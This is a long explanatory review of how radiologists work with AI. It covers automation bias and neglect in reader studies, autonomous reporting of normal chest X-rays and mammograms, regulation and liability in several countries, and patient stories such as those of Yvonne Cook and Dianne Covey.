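Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and counted how often their yes-or-no judgements on 15 findings agreed with the specialists. Accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it, or about one fewer mistake in every 190 judgements. Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad findings and measured how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the reference standard. The two results are therefore compatible, and any average benefit was small.

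Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more from AI, probably because they had more mistakes to correct. Accuracy alone predicted these gains only weakly, but the link became clearer when Martin also considered calibration, the match between a person's confidence and how often they are right. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with better calibration gained more.

A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time but 99 percent confident on average will seldom see a reason to change her mind when the AI disagrees with her, even on the one scan in ten that she gets wrong. An underconfident radiologist may abandon correct opinions.

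*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In its experiment, people seemed to give AI more weight when they believed it was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Like Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, this one found automation neglect.

The evidence on calibration is tentative. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better, a fairly large difference, improved by only half a percentage point more with AI. The link weakened in several of Martin's checks, and was not statistically significant when he used only readings with a clinical history, the closest to normal practice. Nobody has shown that teaching radiologists to judge their own confidence better would make AI more useful to them.

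### Brain tumour MRI: when the team does worse than the AI

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested both AI advice to radiologists and radiologists' advice to AI. Radiologists often inject patients with a gadolinium contrast agent, which makes some tumours light up on MRI. Eleven London consultants each looked at 100 patients' scans from before the injection and predicted whether any tumour would light up afterwards. An AI system trained for this task did the same.

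The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A coin toss would score 0.5.

| | Working alone | With input from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.698 | 0.743 |
| AI | 0.824 | 0.841 |

Eight of the 11 radiologists did better with AI, one did the same and two did slightly worse. But the radiologists with AI still did worse than the AI alone.

This can happen whenever the less accurate party makes the final decision. Suppose the AI is right on 82 of 100 scans and the radiologist on 70. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 8. On the other 32 they disagree, with the AI right on 22 and the radiologist on 10. After seeing the AI's answers, she switches to the AI's answer on 7 of the 22 scans where it is right and on 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. Her score rises from 70 to 74, so the advice helps her. But she overrides the AI on 22 scans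 and is wrong on 15 of them. If she had copied all its answers, she would have scored 82.

For yes-or-no questions, a radiologist with AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if more than half of her overrides are correct. She has to recognise when the AI is wrong, but she doesn't have to be the better reader overall.

The best score in the study, 0.841, came from a formula that made the final decision by combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's answer and stated confidence. The researchers tuned how much weight the radiologist's answer received and how uncertain the AI's prediction had to be before that answer counted. Adding the radiologists' input mainly reduced false alarms, raising specificity from 72.7 to 77.9 percent while sensitivity fell from 92 to 91 percent. The gain in balanced accuracy was small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so it is weak evidence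 that the combination is better than the AI alone.

The benefit to the radiologists is also uncertain. They always read the scans without AI first and then with AI within the same week, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. It may also explain why their average time per case fell from 46 to 31 seconds. The published sensitivity and specificity imply lower balanced accuracies for the radiologists than those reported, about 0.66 alone and 0.73 with AI, perhaps because the researchers used different statistical methods for different measures.

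The task favoured the AI, which had learned from nearly 10,000 patients to predict whether a tumour would light up. Radiologists don't normally have to predict this, because they can look at the scan taken after the injection. The result shows that a radiologist using a better AI can do worse than the AI alone, but it doesn't show that AI is better at diagnosing brain tumours in general.

### When radiologists follow wrong advice

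*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on automation bias, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

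*Augmentation or erosion?* found that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These drops are alarming, though they may be larger than in ordinary practice because the experiment first taught the radiologists to trust the suggestions and then made nearly a third of them wrong. A wrong rating also doesn't always change whether a woman needs more tests.

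Wrong reassurance may be the greater danger in screening, because it can lead radiologists to stop looking for a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cancers. They therefore missed cancers partly because they paid less attention to them, and a warning to "use your own judgement" may not fix that.

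Experience protected radiologists more from AI's errors in an MRI study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries to check for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. By design, half the scans had at least one false AI flag. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots. With AI, that fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

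The same AI helped the inexperienced readers find every aneurysm, whereas they missed 31 percent without it. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88 to 97 percent and specificity stayed at 79 percent. AI can therefore improve readers' overall accuracy even if automation bias leads them astray on some scans. Radiologists may also act on AI findings they don't believe. Two told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted because of the legal risk.

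AI advice improves average accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested students and other readers on X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy if the AI was right on more than about a quarter of the X-rays. The students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so for them it would have to be right on more than about 42 percent.

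#### Doubting the AI more than a colleague

Radiologists can also be quicker to reject an opinion because it comes from software. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using stored mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. A radiologist or a commercial AI product read each mammogram first. A second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. They randomized whether the first reader was a radiologist or AI, and whether the second reader knew which it was.

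Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and none that a colleague had. About half of the 316 correct flags came from the AI, so the second readers dismissed roughly one in 12 of the AI's correct flags.

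However, the second readers also let 201 of 394 false alarms stand across both kinds of first reader, though they might have called some of those scans suspicious without prompting. They corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those on benign masses. So the same readers can show automation neglect on one scan and automation bias on the next, depending on how convincing the marked spot looks.

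The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time when the AI read first and 85 percent when a radiologist read first. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the high share of cancer cases may have made them unusually alert. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.

#### Persuasive explanations

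Readers of medical scans are more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong diagnosis when the chatbot explains it well. In August 2026, Song and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET scans. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that higher-quality explanations made the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion 21 percent lower and the odds of accepting an incorrect one 71 percent higher.

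One patient was a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall. The chatbot wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and supported this with a well-organised description of the CT scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five chose the correct diagnosis, a fungal infection, after seeing the chatbot's explanation.

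Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. Radiologists' expertise also helped the chatbot. GPT-5 was right in 76 percent of cases when it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in only 27 percent. Because the models differed, the gap doesn't measure the value of the descriptions alone.

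### Results from everyday practice

Two recent studies of everyday readings are more encouraging than the experiments, but neither cleanly tests the effect of AI assistance. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a comparison of radiologists with Aidoc's AI on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels at Northwell Health, a US hospital system. The AI detected 55 aneurysms that the radiologists did not report, "a 39% relative increase in detection".

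The radiologists never saw the AI's results, so the 39 percent gain assumes that they would have accepted every correct flag and made no new mistakes. The published percentages imply that the radiologists found about 141 aneurysms and the AI about 166. About 55 of the AI's finds were missed by the radiologists, who found about 30 that the AI missed, so the two complement each other. But the AI raised about 46 false alarms, compared with about 11 for the radiologists, and someone would have to tell the AI's false alarms from its correct flags. If the radiologists had accepted only half of the 55 aneurysms they missed, the gain would have been about 20 percent. They might have accepted even fewer, since arbiters in the study by Warren and colleagues rejected about three-quarters of the AI's correct flags for breast cancers that surfaced later.

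Aidoc's own study did test radiologists who used its AI, a still-experimental product called First Read that drafts reports. Specialists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4 percent of CT reports with First Read and 4.4 percent without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 percent.

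If the results hold up, First Read would prevent about two important discrepancies in every 100 CT reports, a much larger benefit than in the chest X-ray experiment. A full draft may help by listing findings that a tired radiologist would overlook. But the company released the results itself in November 2026 and calls them preliminary. The comparison could be misleading if radiologists used First Read on easier scans, or if the better radiologists used it more. Independent researchers could settle this by randomly assigning scans to the two methods.

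### Could radiologists lose their skills?

To oversee AI, radiologists must be able to read a scan without it, and that ability may fade with disuse. The evidence usually cited for this comes from colonoscopy, not radiology. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not explain the whole drop. Moving a camera through the bowel is also a different skill from reading a still image. To measure any loss in radiology, researchers would have to test the same radiologists without AI before and after a long period of working with it.

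### Which forms of oversight have researchers tested?

The tests on real patients come from breast screening. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's warnings while they read the scan. In PRAIM, they saw them after calling a scan normal, and in Aberdeen, after double reading. Radiologists found additional cancers under each arrangement, but these studies can't show which form of oversight works best because none of them compared two ways of presenting the same advice.

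The simplest change tested in smaller experiments is to tell radiologists where an opinion came from. In the double-reading experiment, second readers who knew that the first reader was an AI corrected one of its errors in 19.1 percent of readings, compared with 13.6 percent when they didn't know. Disclosure did not stop them from dismissing correct AI flags, which they did seven times when they knew the source and six times when they didn't.

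Another option is to show the AI's prediction only when the AI is fairly certain. The chest X-ray experiment suggests this should help, since uncertain predictions did the most harm there. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that withholding uncertain advice reduced errors overall but led to more missed disease, possibly because people take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no disease. A hospital that chose this design would have to decide whether fewer errors overall justified more missed diagnoses.

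Asking radiologists to commit to an opinion before they see the AI's doesn't reliably prevent them from misusing its advice either. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists gave their own opinion first for 50 patients each. Agarwal and colleagues included these readings when they estimated how radiologists weigh advice, and the estimates still showed neglect of the AI's advice and double counting.

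Software could also choose which AI output to show radiologists for each scan. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, developed a method that decides when to consult a person, which AI output to display, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. In tests that included recorded readings by radiologists, it did as well as or better than the alternatives they tried, but they have not tested it with radiologists at work.

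One radical proposal is to stop combining AI's and radiologists' readings on most scans. In an editorial that the Radiological Society of North America announced in July 2025 (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes one version, in which AI reads some scans, radiologists read others, and both read only the rest.

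Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between AI and radiologists for airspace opacity, the cloudy areas that pneumonia and other conditions cause on a chest X-ray. The answer depended on the cost of missing a case. If a miss cost less than $100, AI should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors did better than radiologists working alone and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 in radiologist time that each reading cost.

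If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to send many more cases to a radiologist working with AI. The argument for separating the roles of AI and radiologists therefore depends on mistakes that better training or design might correct. It also depends on a calculation from stored readings, and radiologists might read the remaining cases differently if they knew AI had already taken the clear ones.

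## Can AI report scans without a radiologist?

In the European Union, AI can report scans without a radiologist, but only those it rates as clearly normal. At least two products have the necessary safety certification, one for chest X-rays and one for screening mammograms. National rules prevent some hospitals from using them this way, and British regulations require a person to sign every X-ray report. In a year-long British trial that did not affect patient care, AI classified a fifth of chest X-rays as normal, and about one in 400 of those showed something clinically significant.

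In hospitals' other uses of AI, a physician can reverse the software's reading before it takes effect.

### Clearing only the easy scans

The AI scores each scan as usual, but the hospital sets the threshold very low. If a scan scores below it, the software writes and signs a report saying the scan is normal. A radiologist reads all the others, including those that score only slightly above the threshold. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a sales page for the chest X-ray product ChestLink, says the software is used to answer one question: "does this chest X-ray need a radiologist?"

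A false alarm does little harm in this design, because the radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but if the AI misses an abnormality, the scan is reported as normal without a radiologist checking it. Developers therefore aim for very high sensitivity and accept low specificity. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensitivity was above 99 percent but specificity was only 28 to 67 percent. At 28 percent specificity, radiologists would still have to read nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

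Raising the threshold saves more work but misses more disease. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 114,229 American screening mammograms, including 864 from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The simulation used Mirai, a freely available model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer.

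| Share of mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | AI sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 94.3% |
| 56% | 123 | 75 | 85.8% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 74.2% |

The third column counts only cancers that radiologists had caught, because those are the ones screening would newly miss. As the saving in work grows, more of these cancers are missed per additional mammogram cleared. Raising the saving from 10 to 36 percent misses one more for about every 1,070 additional mammograms cleared, while raising it from 56 to 75 percent misses one more for every 320.

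At the 36 percent setting, the AI would also have cleared 2,444 women without cancer whom radiologists had recalled for more tests.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that letting AI clear 36 percent of mammograms would not increase the total number of missed cancers. The estimate assumes that radiologists would find more cancers if they had fewer scans to read. They had missed 129 cancers among the remaining mammograms, and finding 30 percent of those would add about 39, more than the 30 lost among the cleared mammograms. But the researchers chose 30 percent only as an illustration. If radiologists found 10 percent, they would gain about 13, and screening would miss 17 more cancers than before.

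### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

Companies and researchers often report the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared people who really don't have the disease:

NPV = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false negatives)

At the 75 percent setting, the AI cleared 84,997 women without cancer and 223 with it, so its NPV was 84,997 ÷ 85,220, or 99.7 percent. The NPV was this high even though the AI missed a quarter of the cancers, because only 0.76 percent of the women had cancer. A program that cleared every woman would have had an NPV of 99.2 percent.

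The same AI would have a much lower NPV in a group where half the people had the disease. With a sensitivity of 74 percent and a specificity of 75 percent, it would clear 3,750 of 5,000 healthy people and 1,300 of 5,000 ill ones, giving an NPV of 74 percent.

Chest X-ray studies show the same effect. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues note that in the Spanish emergency department study, the software had an NPV of 99.7 percent for collapsed lungs, although it found only three of the four cases. The effect is more extreme in an Indian study of about a million X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that the software cleared 99.8 percent of the X-rays and missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third, but still had an NPV of 99.9 percent.

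### What happened when researchers tested it on chest X-rays

In early studies, AI appeared to miss far fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists did. In 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues compared a commercial AI tool with radiologists' original reports on chest X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). The tool caught 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3 percent for the reports.

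But the AI and the radiologists were doing different jobs. The AI flagged more than 90 percent of the X-rays as possibly abnormal, including 309 of the 429 normal ones, and a radiologist who flagged that many would miss very little too. The study also counted old scars and harmless variations in anatomy as abnormal, according to Nash and colleagues. The radiologists may therefore have seen some of the findings they were counted as missing, but not thought them worth mentioning.

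A second Danish study, published in 2024, tested only whether AI could rule out "remarkable" X-rays, meaning those with findings that mattered. It included 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to RSNA. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports that, at three thresholds, the AI cleared 24.5, 47.1 and 52.7 percent of the unremarkable X-rays and missed 0.1, 1 and 2 percent of the remarkable ones. Radiologists' reports caught 87.2 percent of the remarkable ones. When the researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity as the reports, it made more critical misses than the radiologists did. Plesner said that the AI's mistakes were, on average, potentially more serious for the patient, probably because radiologists take the patient's condition into account.

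#### Recent results

The best recent evidence comes from a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI's results did not affect anyone's care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on 63,083 chest X-rays. The program classified 12,422 (20 percent) as normal and detected 97 percent of the abnormal X-rays.

Roughly 750 of those 12,422 X-rays were abnormal according to radiologists' reports. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that many came from 412 errors by the language software that sorted the written reports, not from mistakes by the AI. They identified 31 clinically significant misses, mostly of abnormalities that were subtle or overlapped with other structures.

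Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05 percent, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read four-fifths of the 63,083. Among the X-rays the AI would have cleared on its own, the rate was 0.25 percent, or about six patients a year at each site. The true number may be higher, since the trial could not count abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. For the same reason, it can't show whether radiologists miss more than the AI does.

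The largest test in conditions close to live use took place in Moscow, where AI sorted 575,549 preventive chest X-rays as they came in. It classified 54.8 percent as normal, but 290 of those were abnormal. The researchers calculated that the system would cut costs by 43.7 percent.

The Moscow accuracy figures need more caution. A table in the review by Vasilev and colleagues shows no false alarms by the AI, which would mean that 45 percent of people at a routine check had an abnormal X-ray. The same review gives the usual range as 1 to 20 percent. The study probably assumed that every X-ray the AI passed on was abnormal, so its specificity of 100 percent means very little. Vasilev and colleagues, who also ran the Moscow study, rate the overall evidence as low in certainty, yet conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use.

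| Study | X-rays | Share cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (2023) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital (2024) | 20,944 | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates (2024) | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Preventive checks, Moscow (2025) | 575,549 | 54.8% | 1 in 1,090 |
| NHS sites (2026) | 63,083 | 19.7% | 1 in 400 (clinically significant only) |

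The wide range mostly reflects differences in who had the X-ray and what counted as abnormal. Visa applicants are usually healthy, so AI can clear most of their X-rays and seldom be wrong. Hospital patients are often ill, so AI has fewer normal X-rays to clear and more chances to miss something.

Some hospitals use this kind of software every day but keep a person in charge. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan et al., 2023) describes a program that identifies normal X-rays among those ordered by GPs. One trust had been using it since 2022 and another since 2023. Despite the paper's title, both used it as decision support. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink, a program developed by Oxipit, on about 20,000 X-rays. Oxipit reports that it could have cleared 15 to 20 percent of them with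 a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, but a physician there still validates each result. None of these studies shows what happens to patients when no one checks the software's results.

### Who may sign the report?

#### The European Union

ChestLink and Vara's mammography software both have CE marks that allow them to be sold in the EU for reporting normal scans without a radiologist. Both are in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices. Neither product reads MRI. The imaging company Sectra now owns ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

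Vara's certification covers only organised screening, so it does not allow the software to clear a woman who has found a lump. Vara cites the German PRAIM study, which predates the certification. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI alongside radiologists, who still read the scans that the software had tagged as normal.

A CE mark doesn't override national rules. Oxipit says Leiden has not moved to autonomous reporting because Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate the result. Dutch law is probably the obstacle for now, since the AI Act's duty of human oversight will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

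Oversight may also not require a person to read each scan. Vara argues that its monitoring system, ATMON, provides the oversight the Act requires. ATMON tracks equipment changes, the AI's daily output, and the rates of recall and cancer detection at each site. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK does not allow autonomous reporting of X-rays. Nash and colleagues explain that its medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the final report. These regulations also cover mammograms and CT, but not MRI, which uses no ionising radiation. The report must also address what the result means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but software that processes only the image has no access to the patient's history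 or symptoms.

Data protection law also lets patients refuse a decision made solely by a computer if it affects them significantly, so hospitals would need to let them opt out. For now, British hospitals are using AI to assist clinicians. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) introduced a chest X-ray tool in August that can identify up to 124 findings and helps decide which X-rays a clinician should review first.

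#### The United States

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. For X-rays, companies are now developing software that drafts reports. Aidoc's chest X-ray tool, which has an FDA "breakthrough" designation, would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software in November 2026, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Neither designation allows a hospital to replace a radiologist with the software.

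#### India and the AIIMS report

In November 2025, a chest X-ray report from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi spread on social media because its header read "Verified/AI-Radiologist". Software from Qure.ai, the company whose product LungIMPACT tested, had generated the report, which described the X-ray as normal. According to South First's *At AIIMS, an X-ray report now bears an AI’s signature* (2025), a disclaimer at the bottom stated that the findings were preliminary and could not be used alone for a diagnosis.

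The word "verified" in the header suggests that someone had checked the result, but "preliminary" in the disclaimer suggests that someone still had to. South First does not name anyone at AIIMS who reviewed the report, or say whether a radiologist looked at the X-ray before the report went out. It describes some radiology teams that read the scans AI flags and then check only a sample of those it calls normal. The article doesn't say that AIIMS works this way, but if it did, AI would in practice be reporting most of its normal scans on its own. The report is therefore weak evidence that AI has replaced radiologists at AIIMS, and no evidence that Indian regulators have approved such a change.

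### Who is responsible for a mistake?

When AI only advises, the healthcare professional is usually responsible for every resulting decision. Nash and colleagues say that the instructions for commercial products typically include this condition. Radiologists therefore have to answer for disease missed because they rejected a correct flag, and for unnecessary tests done because they accepted a false one. This may make them more cautious, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said it would.

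That rule is hard to apply when no professional has seen the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose the software. Nash and colleagues say that no framework settles this, and they expect court cases to help decide it. Under the AIIMS disclaimer, neither the hospital nor Qure.ai warrants that the report is accurate, so a patient harmed by an error could be unable to hold either responsible.

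Liability is unsettled even where humans still read every scan. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the five LungIMPACT sites and held discussions with patients and carers. Participants did not know whether a physician who relied on the AI or the institution that adopted it would be liable for a wrong diagnosis. Leiden is trying to agree on this in advance, with rules on when a clinician may override the AI, a log of each decision, and insurance for cases where the two disagree.

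### The case for removing the reader

The UK has about 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. AI that only helps radiologists read scans does little to shorten that queue. In one study that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed, AI saved radiologists 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, or a total of about eight hours for 11 radiologists over four months. Radiologists would have to stop reading some scans to save much more time.

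The Leiden hospital does about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three or four minutes to report. If AI cleared 15 to 20 percent of them, radiologists would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, or one to two months of one person's working time. That saving is useful but modest, and it is probably an overestimate, because normal X-rays tend to be quicker to report.

Patients would also get normal results sooner. In the Singapore study, the AI's result was ready an average of nearly 14 hours before the radiologist's report. That would spare some people a night of worry, although a similar time saving in LungIMPACT did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses.

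Another argument for reporting scans without a radiologist is that human review can make the result worse. In the brain tumour MRI study, radiologists with AI did worse than the AI alone. But that result can't be applied to normal chest X-rays, where the AI makes fewer mistakes than radiologists but its mistakes may be more dangerous.

### The case against

Software is most likely to fail on rare or subtle abnormalities, and if it reports scans alone, there is no radiologist who might notice them. Hospitals usually find such errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, which they can't do if only the software reads the scan. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has cleared.

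If radiologists re-read only a small sample of scans, they could take years to notice that the software had deteriorated. Suppose they re-read 5 percent of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal in the British trial, about 620 a year. With one serious miss in every 400, they would expect to find one or two a year. If the software missed twice as many, they would expect to find about three, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

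Excess flags are easier to spot than missed cancers, because anyone can count flags without knowing who has cancer. When Google's system flagged far too many women in London, the team corrected the threshold within about two weeks. A monitoring system like Vara's should catch such a problem quickly, but it is less clear how soon it would detect that the AI was missing a few more cancers than before. The radiologist Warren Gefter, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, says the reliable, real-time drift detection that autonomous AI needs does not yet exist. He accepts, though, that AI performs well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal chest X-rays.

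Removing the normal scans would also leave radiologists with harder cases on average. Radiologists who rarely saw a normal X-ray might become less sure of what one looks like, and trainees would have fewer normal scans to learn from. Hospitals could reduce both problems by mixing some normal scans back in, but they would save less time.

Patients are wary too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues attribute to the Royal College of Radiologists, 80 percent of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI. One patient in the study by Stavropoulou and colleagues wanted to hear bad news from a person. This objection is weaker here because an autonomous system would deliver only good news, but the patient would have to trust that the news was true.

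Storey and colleagues propose a more cautious use of the same software, in which hospitals would move the X-rays that AI classifies as normal to the back of the queue so that radiologists read the more suspicious ones first. Radiologists would still have just as many X-rays to read, but the 31 patients with significant misses would have had a late report instead of a wrong one, since the radiologists' reports revealed the AI's mistakes in the trial.

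## What do stories of AI saving lives show?

These stories show that AI can catch physicians' mistakes, but not how often it does or how many new mistakes it causes. In three of the five well-known cases below, an AI flag led to a correct diagnosis. In another, a chatbot gave good advice without analysing a scan. In the shoulder MRI case, nobody has established whether the AI or the radiologist was right.

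| Patient | What the AI received | The AI's output | What staff had concluded | What confirmed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yvonne Cook, Aberdeen | Mammogram | Recall, with the suspicious area outlined | No recall needed | Further scans and tissue from the tumour |
| Dianne Covey, Surrey | Chest X-ray | Urgent flag | Accounts conflict | CT, biopsy and surgery |
| Unnamed man, 49 | Typed symptoms | Possible ulcer or appendicitis, ask for a CT | Acid reflux | CT and surgery |
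| Antoine Finkelstein | Shoulder MRI | No tendon tear | Partial tendon tear | Nothing so far |
| Louie Quiros, New York | Heart tracing | High risk of heart disease | Asthma | Heart ultrasound |

### A breast cancer that double reading had cleared

Cook, in her 60s, had a routine mammogram in May 2023, during the GEMINI study. Software called Mia flagged it after double reading had cleared it. Senior readers looked again and recalled her, and doctors found a small lobular cancer, the second most common type of breast cancer, at grade 2 of 3. She took a drug that blocks oestrogen, had two operations and a week of radiotherapy, and kept working throughout.

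The University of Aberdeen, which led the evaluation, published her story with the results. Employees of Mia's developer co-authored the study, but de Vries and colleagues did not give the company access to the workspace where they analysed the data.

In Cook's account, the tumour was "too small to be detected by the human eye". Rigley reported the same claim for the radio station LBC in *AI spots breast cancer too small for doctors to see*. *The Machine That Found What No One Was Looking For* (2026), in the Aberdeen student newspaper The Gaudie, made the claim about another GEMINI patient, Barbara.

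The study gives little support for this claim. Mia could not recall anyone by itself. The senior readers were instructed to recall women with visible suspicious findings or subtle changes, so they presumably saw at least a subtle change in Cook's mammogram once the software pointed to it. The cancer's size alone doesn't explain the miss either. Seven of the 11 cancers found with AI were smaller than 15 millimetres, but ordinary double reading in the same study found 49 that small.

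Cook believes that without the AI she would have learned of the cancer at her next mammogram three years later, or when she felt a lump. That is likely, because she had no symptoms and the routine reading had cleared her. She also thinks she might have needed more surgery and chemotherapy. This is plausible, but nobody can tell how fast her tumour would have grown, and she might well have survived a later diagnosis. Cook talks about her luck and easier treatment, and doesn't say that the AI saved her life.

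### A lung cancer with three versions

Covey, a 69-year-old retired hospital worker with a persistent cough, had a chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey County Hospital in late 2024. Software from Harrison.ai, then called Annalise.ai, flagged the X-ray. She had a CT scan, and surgeons later removed a stage 1 lung cancer. The published accounts agree on these events but differ on what the staff had concluded before the software flagged the X-ray.

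In a press interview republished by the blog Antera News as *AI Detected My Lung Cancer After Doctors Missed It* (2025), Covey said a radiographer had cleared her X-ray, but the hospital was installing the AI that day and used it to re-analyse the morning's scans. Digital Watch's *Lung cancer caught early thanks to AI* says instead that "human radiologists" had missed the cancer.

The BBC's *AI cancer diagnosis 'might have saved my life'* reports that Covey "was told that doctors had spotted something suspicious" and that the AI analysis led to the diagnosis. The article, which quotes a hospital spokesperson, doesn't mention a normal reading.

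The company's chief clinical officer, Mark Phillips, gives its version in *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*. He describes a busy X-ray with a very subtle shadow that, on most days, might have led to a repeat X-ray in six weeks. He cites the BBC report for her case, but neither the subtle shadow nor the six weeks appears in that report.

A similar case at another English hospital suggests how these versions might fit together. In *How technology and timing came together for a potentially life-saving diagnosis*, Harrison.ai describes a man in his 20s who had a chest X-ray. The radiographers who took it saw nothing wrong in a quick preliminary check and sent him home to wait for the formal report. The software then flagged the X-ray and moved it to the top of the queue, and a reporting radiographer, who has extra training in interpreting images, agreed with the flag.

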